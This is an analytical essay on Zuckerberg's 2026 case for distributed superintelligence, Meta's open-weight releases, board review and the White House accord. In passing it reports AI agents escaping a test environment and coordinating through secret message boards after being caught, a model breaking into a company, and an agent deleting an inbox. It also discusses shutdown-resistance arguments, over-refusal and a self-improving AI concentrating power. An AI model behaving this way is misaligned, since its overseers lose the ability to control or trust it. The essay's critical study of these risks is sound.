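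Zuckerberg's hacking example is stronger. He says Hugging Face relied on openly available models to patch vulnerabilities after its recent security incident. That is evidence that open models help defenders, although the patches came after OpenAI's agents had got in. Defenders also have to protect everything, because attackers choose the time and the target. Zuckerberg seems to accept part of this, since he wants AI companies to commit engineers to helping the government secure critical systems in the near term.

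In both thought experiments, the AI does what its owner wants. They show how a balance of power might work between people who have obedient AI systems, but not whether the systems would obey.

### Alignment as loyalty to the user

Zuckerberg's answer begins by redefining alignment. He writes that most laboratories use alignment to enforce one central set of values. He gives the example of a leading model, which he doesn't name, that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta would instead make sure that an agent shares its user's goals and values, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

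This is a reasonable complaint about overbearing products, but it confuses the question of whose goals an AI system should serve with the question of whether the system will reliably serve anyone's goals, including in situations its designers did not foresee. The school letter is an example of the first problem, while loss of control comes mainly from the second. Russell's coffee robot had exactly the goal its user gave it, and it still had a reason to stop people from switching it off.

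The definition also makes limits on what an agent will do very important, because an agent that fully shares a criminal's goals would help commit crimes. Somebody has to set those limits, and for Meta's agents that will be Meta, so some values will still be set centrally.

Zuckerberg then treats wide adoption as the sign that Meta has succeeded. He argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so alignment has to work before billions of people will adopt them. If billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, he concludes, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He says this should be enough for a safe balance of power.

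The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can trust something untrustworthy. Daly observes that billions of people used Facebook, and that "adoption only proves adoption." Even experts misjudge AI agents, as Meta's Summer Yue did with one that deleted her inbox.

Mass use would still be a very good test for faults that appear in everyday tasks. If 3 billion people each asked their agent for ten things a day, a fault that appeared once in a million requests would show up 30,000 times a day, and Meta would soon hear about it. But 30 billion successful requests a day would be almost no evidence of how an agent would behave if it had the chance to take over a data centre, because planning meals and booking flights never gives it that chance. Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real company even though it took harmful actions in only 1.1% of cases on a well-known misalignment test.

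Users may also fail to notice harm to other people, or not mind it. If an agent hacks its owner's competitor to finish a job, the owner still gets the result they wanted.

Zuckerberg made a more modest version of the argument in a social media post on September 15. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him as writing that people won't want misaligned agents, so laboratories have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". This is easier to defend because laboratories can have an incentive to solve the problem without having solved it. He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Liability gives companies a reason to care about people other than their customers, but it works badly for catastrophes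 because the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

### An AI that improves itself

In the essay, Zuckerberg describes a dilemma about recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that refuses to let its system direct "a substantial amount of compute capacity" (computing power) towards doing so will fall behind. But a system that improves itself might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. It could then become "the singular superintelligence we fear", more powerful than everyone else combined, while running on only a fraction of the world's compute.

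In 2024 Zuckerberg had expected the slow construction of power plants to prevent a sudden leap like this, but in August 2026 he described a system that wouldn't need new plants.

Zuckerberg considers one solution in which several laboratories reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems keep one another in check. He doubts this would work, because he sees no reason to expect such systems to be benevolent. He prefers that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies together build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while still committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

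Whether this works depends on how large the fraction is, and Zuckerberg doesn't say. Suppose the self-improving system gets 5% of all compute and becomes 100 times as efficient, while everything else stays the same. Of every 100 units of compute, its 5 do the work of 500, and everyone else's 95 do the work of 95. The system then has 500/595, or about 84%, of the effective intelligence, even though people direct 95% of the compute.

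More generally, if the system has a share *f* of the compute and becomes *g* times as efficient, its share of the effective intelligence is *gf* / (*gf* + 1 − *f*).

| Share of compute given to self-improvement | Gain in efficiency | Who has the gain | The system's share of effective intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 times | Only the system | 34% |
| 5% | 100 times | Only the system | 84% |
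| 1% | 100 times | Only the system | 50% |
| 0.3% | 100 times | Only the system | 23% |
| 5% | 100 times | Everyone | 5% |

If people are to keep about three-quarters of the effective intelligence after a 100-fold gain, the self-improving system can have only about 0.3% of the compute. That is hard to call "a substantial amount", which is what Zuckerberg says a laboratory must use to avoid falling behind. He requires that people direct most of the intelligence, but his rule is about compute. If a system improves itself enough, which is the case he is worried about, people could control most of the compute without directing most of the intelligence.

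Zuckerberg's best possible reply, shown in the last row of the table, is that the laboratory could restore the balance by copying each improvement into everyone's personal agents. But somebody would have to understand, check and install the improvement before the system used its lead. He writes elsewhere in the essay that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". The improvements would also come from a system that, by his own definition, is pursuing its own goals, so people would be relying for protection on agents modified to that system's designs.

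Nobody can measure "effective intelligence" as a single quantity, and having 84% of it might not be enough to take over anything. But people's share may be less useful than its size suggests, because billions of agents would be using it for separate tasks while the self-improving system could concentrate on one aim.

Daly calls the passage "Pascal's wager with a purchase order attached", because Zuckerberg gives no mechanism or probability for the 100-fold gain and then concludes that Meta should build more data centres. The phrase fairly describes how well the conclusion suits Meta, but Zuckerberg presents the gain as theoretical, and a company trying to build such systems should be thinking about it.

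The compute split has some value because a laboratory that puts less compute into self-improvement will probably improve its systems more slowly, which gives people more time to notice trouble. In September Zuckerberg called committing most compute to people "one of the best ways to ensure we develop this technology safely". His claim is plausible as far as slowing self-improvement goes, but the split doesn't secure the balance of power.

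His other safeguard is for laboratories to carefully watch a self-improving system's objectives and their own ability to control them, and to "coordinate and adjust" if they see signs of harmful behaviour. *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Memo*, an online commentary, points out that he names no condition under which Meta would slow down. Zuckerberg also says that letting an AI direct its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as people have more power overall. His approach therefore depends on a balance of power that his proposal doesn't guarantee, or on people detecting a problem early enough to act.

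### Attack and defence in biology

Zuckerberg's general rule for dealing with misuse is that defenders must always have more resources than attackers. He writes that defenders will have more compute and sometimes better models. Compute helps less in biology, where defenders still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

He gives four replies. Criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is little money in it. Governments can control dangerous materials more easily than knowledge. Faster science and faster approval of treatments will improve defences. Finally, he says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy".

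The second reply is the best. Instructions are useless to someone who can't get the materials, and controls on materials protect people whether the instructions come from an AI model or a textbook. The reply about history is weaker because the record comes from a period when few people had the necessary skill, and the worry is that AI will give it to many more.

Wide distribution also makes a successful attack more likely. Suppose one person in 10 million would try to release a pathogen if they knew how. Among 3 billion users, that is 300 people. If police and controls on materials stop 99% of them, three still succeed. The real numbers could be far lower, but having stronger defenders on average is not enough when a single success can kill very large numbers of people.

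Waiting for harmful examples is therefore a poor policy. Daly calls it a terrible standard for events that are "rare but catastrophic". Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of". The policy is especially poor for open weights, because people already have the model by the time a company adjusts its strategy.

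Meta's rules are stricter than the approach in Zuckerberg's essay. Under its April framework, the company tests models before releasing them. It had rated every version of Muse Spark, before safeguards, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons, although nobody had used one in an attack. Zuckerberg also writes that laboratories should keep working to reduce these risks in their models. If Meta follows its framework, it will act before a disaster happens, but its safety in biology will then come more from testing and restriction than from a balance of power.

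### Whether AI systems would check one another

The argument also depends on many AI systems acting as rivals. Zuckerberg expects them to compete, much as businesses do in an economy, because each agent would serve a different person. He adds that having several leading laboratories whose models have different values would help.

But competitors sometimes cooperate, and businesses form cartels even where the law forbids them. AI agents have already worked together against their developer's wishes. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking out of a test environment, and set up new ones after OpenAI found and deleted the first. Because these agents all came from one company, this is weak evidence about what agents from rival companies would do, but much better evidence about billions of personal agents running on the same Meta model.

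Agents built on one model would also share its faults. If ten teams independently built models that each had a 10% chance of some hidden dangerous tendency, the chance that all ten models had it would be one in 10 billion, and the sound ones might restrain the others. If the ten were copies of one model with different users, the chance would be 10%. Giving each copy a different person's goals wouldn't help if the fault lay in how the model pursues any goal.

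Having several laboratories with different models would reduce this danger, as Zuckerberg says. But he also defends distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as essential to open-source AI. Distillation probably makes models more alike, and may pass some of one model's faults to another.

Even when rivals stay rivals, the result may not be peaceful. Newton's column takes its title from a television series in which one family with dragons imposes a brutal peace, and civil war breaks out once a second side has dragons. Powerful rivals have often fought each other in real history too, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain why superintelligent ones would settle into a stable balance.

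### Meta as a concentration of power

If Meta supplied agents to billions of people, it would itself be very powerful. Zuckerberg's response is that Meta would offer a private mode in which even the company could not see a user's information. It would align agents with their users' goals, resume releasing some open models, and support a market with many laboratories. He also proposed giving Meta's board a say in model releases.

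Privacy would be a real limit on Meta, but a company that can't read an agent's conversations may still be able to change the agent, raise its price or turn it off. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long argued for decentralised AI, replied that people whose agents run on Meta's infrastructure and under its licences receive access, not power. He compared this arrangement to "home ownership in a company town", as quoted by Shimabukuro (2026) in a roundup written with an AI model's help. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI manifesto runs into reality* adds that people shouldn't trust an assistant if advertisers can pay to have it steer them, a natural worry about a company that depends on advertising revenue.

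Open weights partly resolve Goertzel's objection, because people can run small models on their own computers without Meta's permission, though they can't run the largest ones. Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that owning compute is as important a form of power as owning a model's weights. Under Zuckerberg's plan, the companies would decide how much compute goes to people and how much to AI self-improvement. Goodman would rather governments regulated compute as they have regulated telephone networks, by requiring owners to serve everyone on fair terms.

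Compute is already concentrated in a few companies. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, writes that five companies, including Meta, own two-thirds of the world's supply, while Goodman attributes more than 70% to four companies, not including Meta. Both figures come from the research group Epoch AI. They conflict, but either one is hard to reconcile with a balance of power that favours individuals.

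Some people who distrust Meta still agreed with much of the essay. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about open-source AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Lane thought shared access would help people protect themselves when AI can hack voting systems. But he said that if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit, and he wanted as much competition as possible. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) was also sympathetic to the principle, but noted that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power at about the time Meta fell behind in AI, after years of closing Facebook to outside developers.

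These critics expose a weakness in Zuckerberg's position but don't refute his principle. If AI is safer when many independent parties hold power over it, that is also a reason to spread power away from Meta, including control of data centres and the software that runs the agents.

### Slowing down instead

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, rejected the principle itself. Chan and Ortutay report that he pointed to the recent break-ins by AI models, including Meta's, and asked why Meta thought "they — or anyone" could control something far more capable. He wanted governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development and steer companies towards tools that people can control. His objection challenges the assumption behind all four steps, that people can control a superintelligence. If they can't, giving one to each person produces billions of uncontrolled systems,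 and their owners' conflicting interests no longer matter much.

The break-ins show that companies were struggling to contain much weaker systems. They don't prove that control is impossible, since Meta's and Anthropic's resulted from badly configured tests. Zuckerberg didn't discuss Meta's break-in in the essay. In an interview that Shimabukuro quotes, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

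Some people inside Meta were more worried about the pace of AI development. Platformer reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, then Meta's vice president of AI research, asked the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI down. In September Dario Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

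Zuckerberg declined to join them. He wrote that each lab could already move at whatever pace safety required, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. In the August essay he had also warned that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. That is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, but a much weaker one to a slowdown that includes China.

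The delay shows that Meta will sometimes hold back a product. It is weaker evidence that Meta would hold back on self-improvement, because Zuckerberg himself argues that a laboratory that does so alone will lose to those that don't. Companies in that position need an agreement that also binds their rivals, which is what Amodei was proposing.

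## The return to open weights and new oversight, August–December 2026

On August 10, 2026, the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta released the weights of a small model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model. It did so on October 15, but by then it had a better model, whose weights it did not release. Zuckerberg also promised Meta's directors a role in approving releases. By December the company had agreed to hire an outside auditor under an accord with the White House.

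### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compressed each weight to four bits, which brought the model under 20 gigabytes and let it run on a home computer with a single graphics card. Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open release in more than a year. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without Llama's limits on who may use the model or for what.

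Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it on Muse Spark's outputs. If a training text contains "the cup fell and broke", a model trained only on the text learns that "broke" came next. Muse Spark can provide a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 70% for "broke", 20% for "spilled" and almost nothing for "sang", so the small model learns more from each example. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), Meta began with this method, then trained Glimmer on longer material about agents' work, and finally on reasoning, programming and agent tasks.

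Meta explains in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under the company's April framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta had promised preparedness reports only for frontier releases, so Glimmer didn't need one. The company assessed the model anyway and rated it moderate risk or lower for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

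Meta tested Glimmer itself only for the first of those ratings. On VCT, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37.0%, compared with 43.5% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 48.0% for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Gemma also did better than Glimmer on two similar laboratory tests. People could download both models before Glimmer's release, so Glimmer probably gave attackers very little they didn't already have.

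Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from the original Muse Spark, a broadly stronger model with the same ratings. But Meta had tested Muse Spark as a closed model, assuming that attackers couldn't retrain it, and anyone can retrain Glimmer. A weaker model trained specifically for hacking could outperform a stronger one without that training. The inference is probably still correct, because the original Muse Spark failed every attack that required moving through several computers, and Glimmer would have to improve a great deal to become dangerous. Even so, inferring the ratings is a less careful basis for an open release than the April framework seemed to promise.

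### The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta meant to open versions of its new models eventually, after making sure that they didn't add new levels of safety risk, while keeping some pieces proprietary. Muse Spark 1.2 still came out closed on August 5, and Meta promised its weights just five days later, as Patience pointed out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow "in the next few weeks", but Meta took more than nine weeks to release them.

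The October model has a different name, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. Its weights differ from the August ones because Meta gave the open version extra safety training. Some observers suspected that this had damaged the model, since it did worse than the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the extra training lowered the model's score by only about one point on a widely used index of model ability. Meta therefore kept its promise, though later than it had suggested and with an altered model.

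The delay also made the promise less significant. In August, Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market, but by October a newer Muse Spark was out.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed |
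| Muse Wonder | Mid-October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | Open weights, Meta's own licence |

Muse Wonder is the large improvement. Lambert places it close to the leading models from OpenAI and Google on standard tests, and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5. At release, Muse Spark Open was by far the strongest American open-weight model, but it was weaker than the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been out for two to three months.

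Its lead among American open-weight models lasted less than two months. By December 3, Amazon's Ergo was the best of them, about six months behind the best closed models on the market, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight model overall, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

### What people can do with Muse Spark Open

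Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses 42 billion of them for each word fragment. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two Apple Mac Studio computers can run it. The two computers together have about 1,024 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter the model would need 1,632 gigabytes, so to fit it has to be compressed to roughly one byte per parameter, or 816 gigabytes.

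This matters for safety because Tse and colleagues had been somewhat reassured by the size of the largest open models, which they thought only well-resourced groups could exploit. A small business can afford two expensive desktop computers. Removing the refusals from a model this large takes much more hardware than running it, but only one group has to do it and share the result.

The licence is much stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert explains that a company with total revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to put the model in its products. That is $240 million a year, which a great many companies make. Llama's equivalent limit was 700 million monthly users, which affected only a handful. Developers must also display "Built with Muse" and accept Meta's list of forbidden uses. Lambert expects many people to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst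 violations.

### Whether the release followed Meta's rules

Meta had rated every earlier Muse Spark model it reported on as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and in July it couldn't rule out high risk for hacking. Under the April framework, Meta may publish the weights of a high-risk model only if the safeguards still work after someone retrains the model. So Meta had to show either that Muse Spark Open was less dangerous than its predecessors or that its safeguards would still work after retraining.

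In the announcement, Meta wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that its results showed strong safeguards. Meta did not rate any of the three risks there or mention tests in which an attacker retrains the model. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

The main safeguard it described was the extra safety training, which according to PyTorch makes the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". That is a sensible goal, because people who download a model don't have to run the filters Meta uses in its own products. But retraining may still remove the model's refusals, and the same post explains how to retrain it with TorchTitan, a free tool from Meta's engineers.

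Removing dangerous knowledge would be a more robust safeguard. Meta had filtered dangerous material out of the original Muse Spark's training data, and later versions may have benefited, but the October announcement mentions no further removal for the open release. The loss of only one point on a general index suggests that the extra training mostly changed which requests the model would carry out, rather than what it knew. This evidence is weak because losing specific knowledge, such as how to culture a virus, would barely affect a general index.

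The most useful figure for judging the release would be how often the model still refuses dangerous biology requests after a competent attacker has retrained it. If refusals drop from 98% before retraining to 5% afterwards, Meta broke its own rule. If they drop only to 90%, Meta has found a safeguard that survives retraining, which other developers would badly want to copy.

Meta also should have published the full safety report before releasing the weights. If a closed model comes out before its report, critics can still read the report and persuade the company to change the model, but they can't do this once the weights are out. Meta said it had used a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", although it had assessed Glimmer in August under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. This may only be a new name, but Meta didn't explain it in the announcement, and a company that wants outsiders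 to check its releases against its rules should make clear which rules it used.

There is a good argument that none of this made much practical difference. Stronger Chinese models were already free to download, so an attacker had little reason to wait for Meta's. Meta accepted that argument in its 2025 rules but not in its 2026 rules.

### Zuckerberg's defence of distillation

A developer can also use distillation to copy abilities from a rival's model, by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica.

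Zuckerberg took the other side in an essay on Meta's website. He defended a general right to learn from "anything you can observe" and argued that America could not lead in open-source AI if it restricted distillation. He also pointed out that all AI models derive from human knowledge, which is a fair point against companies that trained on other people's writing but object to others training on their models' outputs.

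Free distillation would make it less useful to keep a model closed for safety reasons, because rivals could copy many of its abilities without its safeguards. A rival's model would learn nothing about a weapon from a closed model that refuses to help with one, but it could still learn general skills in biology or programming, and its owner could add dangerous material later.

The principle also suits Meta because it has been trying to catch up, and so has more to learn from its rivals than they have to learn from it. And Meta doesn't fully apply the principle to itself. Lambert reports that the conditions on Muse Spark Open extend to the model's outputs, which leaves it legally unclear whether other developers can safely train on them. By contrast, in July 2024 Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's output to improve other companies' models.

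### China, power and profit

Zuckerberg had good reason to worry about Chinese open models. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one except Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection. Zuckerberg wanted American models to win on quality rather than through government restrictions on Chinese ones, and he asked Washington to ease the limits on training data that he thought were holding American models back. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* also connects Meta's release to pressure from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

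China's lead in open models also weakened the objection, made in 2024, that Meta's openness was giving Llama to the Chinese military. In October 2026 anyone in China who wanted an open model could use a better Chinese one.

His other public reason, keeping power from concentrating in a few laboratories, fits the releases less well. He wrote in August that the most dangerous scenario is a laboratory keeping its strongest models to itself, which implies that the strongest model is the one that most needs to be open. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang mentioned security and performance when explaining the company's approach. Letting customers use a closed model spreads some of its benefits, but Meta still decides what they can do with it, and Zuckerberg had criticised others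 for that kind of control.

Commercial reasons explain the release better. Nolan thought Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An open model that is good but not Meta's best attracts developers without giving away the main product, and the revenue limit in the licence lets Meta seek payment from companies that earn more than the limit. Patience sees the strategy as a way to reach people through hardware that Meta doesn't control. In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open source partly as an escape from Apple's rules, but two years later Meta was recommending Apple's computers as the best way to run its model on a desktop. People who run the model on their own computers also pay for the chips and electricity themselves.

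Muse Spark 1.3 offers a small test of these explanations. In early September, Meta would not say whether it would open the model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. PyTorch reports that Muse Spark Open and 1.3 share the same base model, so they differ only in their later training. That makes it hard to see why one would be safe to release and the other much too dangerous. The commercial reason for selling the newer model and giving away the older one is easier to see.

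Avoiding European regulation was probably not a major motive. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin explains that the exemption does not cover the most advanced models.

The stated reasons may still be sincere. Zuckerberg can believe that open models protect people from concentrated power while opening only those that Meta loses little by releasing. In April 2024 he told Patel that he would give models away as long as doing so helped Meta, and the 2026 releases are consistent with that.

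### What the directors can do

In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He said Meta was therefore "implementing" a structure in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other labs to do the same.

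This would fill a gap, because the April framework gave the board no power over releases. Muse Spark Open was a chance for Meta to show the new arrangement at work. Meta wrote in its announcement that the model had met the framework's thresholds, but it did not mention the directors or any review by them, so readers could not tell whether one had taken place.

Zuckerberg's wording is also weaker for individual releases than for the criteria. The directors must approve the criteria, so they can presumably reject bad ones. For each model, they only review whether it complies, and he didn't say what happens if they decide it doesn't.

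Suppose the criteria require safeguards that survive retraining, and the directors conclude that a new model's safeguards don't. If Zuckerberg still wants to release it, he can try to persuade them or ask them to approve looser criteria. If they refuse, he can use his 60.8% of the votes to replace them with people who agree with him. In the essay he acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", but he didn't offer to give up any of that control.

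The directors could still slow Zuckerberg down. Replacing them takes time and attracts attention, and a director who resigned over the safety of a model would embarrass Meta in front of regulators, customers and its own staff. That might be enough to stop a careless release, particularly if Zuckerberg was unsure about it. The threat of embarrassment would be much less effective if he was convinced that Meta had to release the model or fall behind. The arrangement would bind him more firmly if Meta promised to publish the directors' findings, or if he let other shareholders choose the directors who make them.

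The directors will also depend on Meta's staff for information. A part-time director can read that a model passed its tests, but can't easily discover that the tests were too simple. The promised power applies to releases, but Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a test, and a system that improves itself could become dangerous before anyone proposes to release it.

### Early copies for the government

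Zuckerberg also proposed that leading laboratories share new models with the American government during training instead of waiting until it ends. They would provide some checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights that developers save regularly, and send engineers to help the government use them.

If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the government could use an early copy to find and fix them in power grids and hospitals before the public gets the model. Meta's essay presents this as a way to improve security without delaying releases, though Zuckerberg conceded that taking more time might be safer when America's lead is longer than a few months.

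The proposal makes sense for hacking risks, where advance warning is valuable. But developers often add the skills an agent needs late in training, so an official who tests an unfinished model in June might find nothing alarming, even if the model is dangerous by September. Repairs also take time, and operators of essential services won't necessarily hurry just because the warning came from an AI model.

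Zuckerberg preferred "close proactive collaboration" to a fixed review that every model has to pass. His proposal would give the government no power to act on the dangers it learned about. If officials found that a model could help design a pathogen, they could warn the laboratory, but the laboratory would still decide what to do. Each extra copy of the weights would also give spies another opportunity to steal them.

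The proposal is also in some tension with his own argument about power. He worried about governments becoming tyrannical, but proposed giving one government the strongest models before its citizens have them. He thought private agents and wide access would keep power balanced, but by his own account even a short lead is very valuable.

### The White House accord

The government adopted a different approach on September 29, when President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

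The accord became more concrete in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

Meta already had a safety team, so the first commitment should be easy to meet, even though Meta parted with its recruits from Virtue AI within days of the signing. The second is more demanding, because an auditor could check what outsiders have had to take on trust, such as whether Meta's systems for spotting dangerous users work and whether staff ran every test the framework requires. In 2025 Meta had refused the European code, which also called for outside auditors where appropriate, so agreeing to hire one was a change.

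The effect of these commitments depends on the details. The companies have to choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due. If an auditor can only confirm that Meta followed its own rules, it can't object that the rules are too loose. The commitments are also voluntary, so Meta could abandon them more easily than it could ignore a law.

The president overseeing the accord has a financial interest in one of the companies. Trump's accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares on August 21, according to a disclosure described in Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026). The purchase is a reason to prefer oversight that doesn't depend on the White House alone, though it doesn't show that he has favoured Meta.

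### Wang on keeping humans in charge

By late November Wang was saying publicly that superintelligence was coming and that the next year would be critical. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he expected systems to surpass the best humans in science, problem-solving and technology. The same week, Axios reported a dispute among AI leaders over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to such systems. Some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand it over in many cases. Wang and Sam Altman, without naming Anthropic, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will.

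Nearly everyone in the dispute could agree with Wang's general principle, but it is harder to apply inside a laboratory. In his August essay, Zuckerberg had accepted that a self-improving AI would direct some of a laboratory's computing power towards its own goals. The two men don't strictly contradict each other, because people could remain in charge of society while an AI ran a research programme. But Wang and his co-authors had warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fully automated research of this kind, if run at full speed, would probably end in a loss of control.

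If Wang still believes that, keeping humans in charge requires Meta to limit how much of its own research it lets AI systems do without people. The April framework includes tests for whether a model can replace a senior AI engineer, but it doesn't set a fixed point at which Meta would stop using a model that can.
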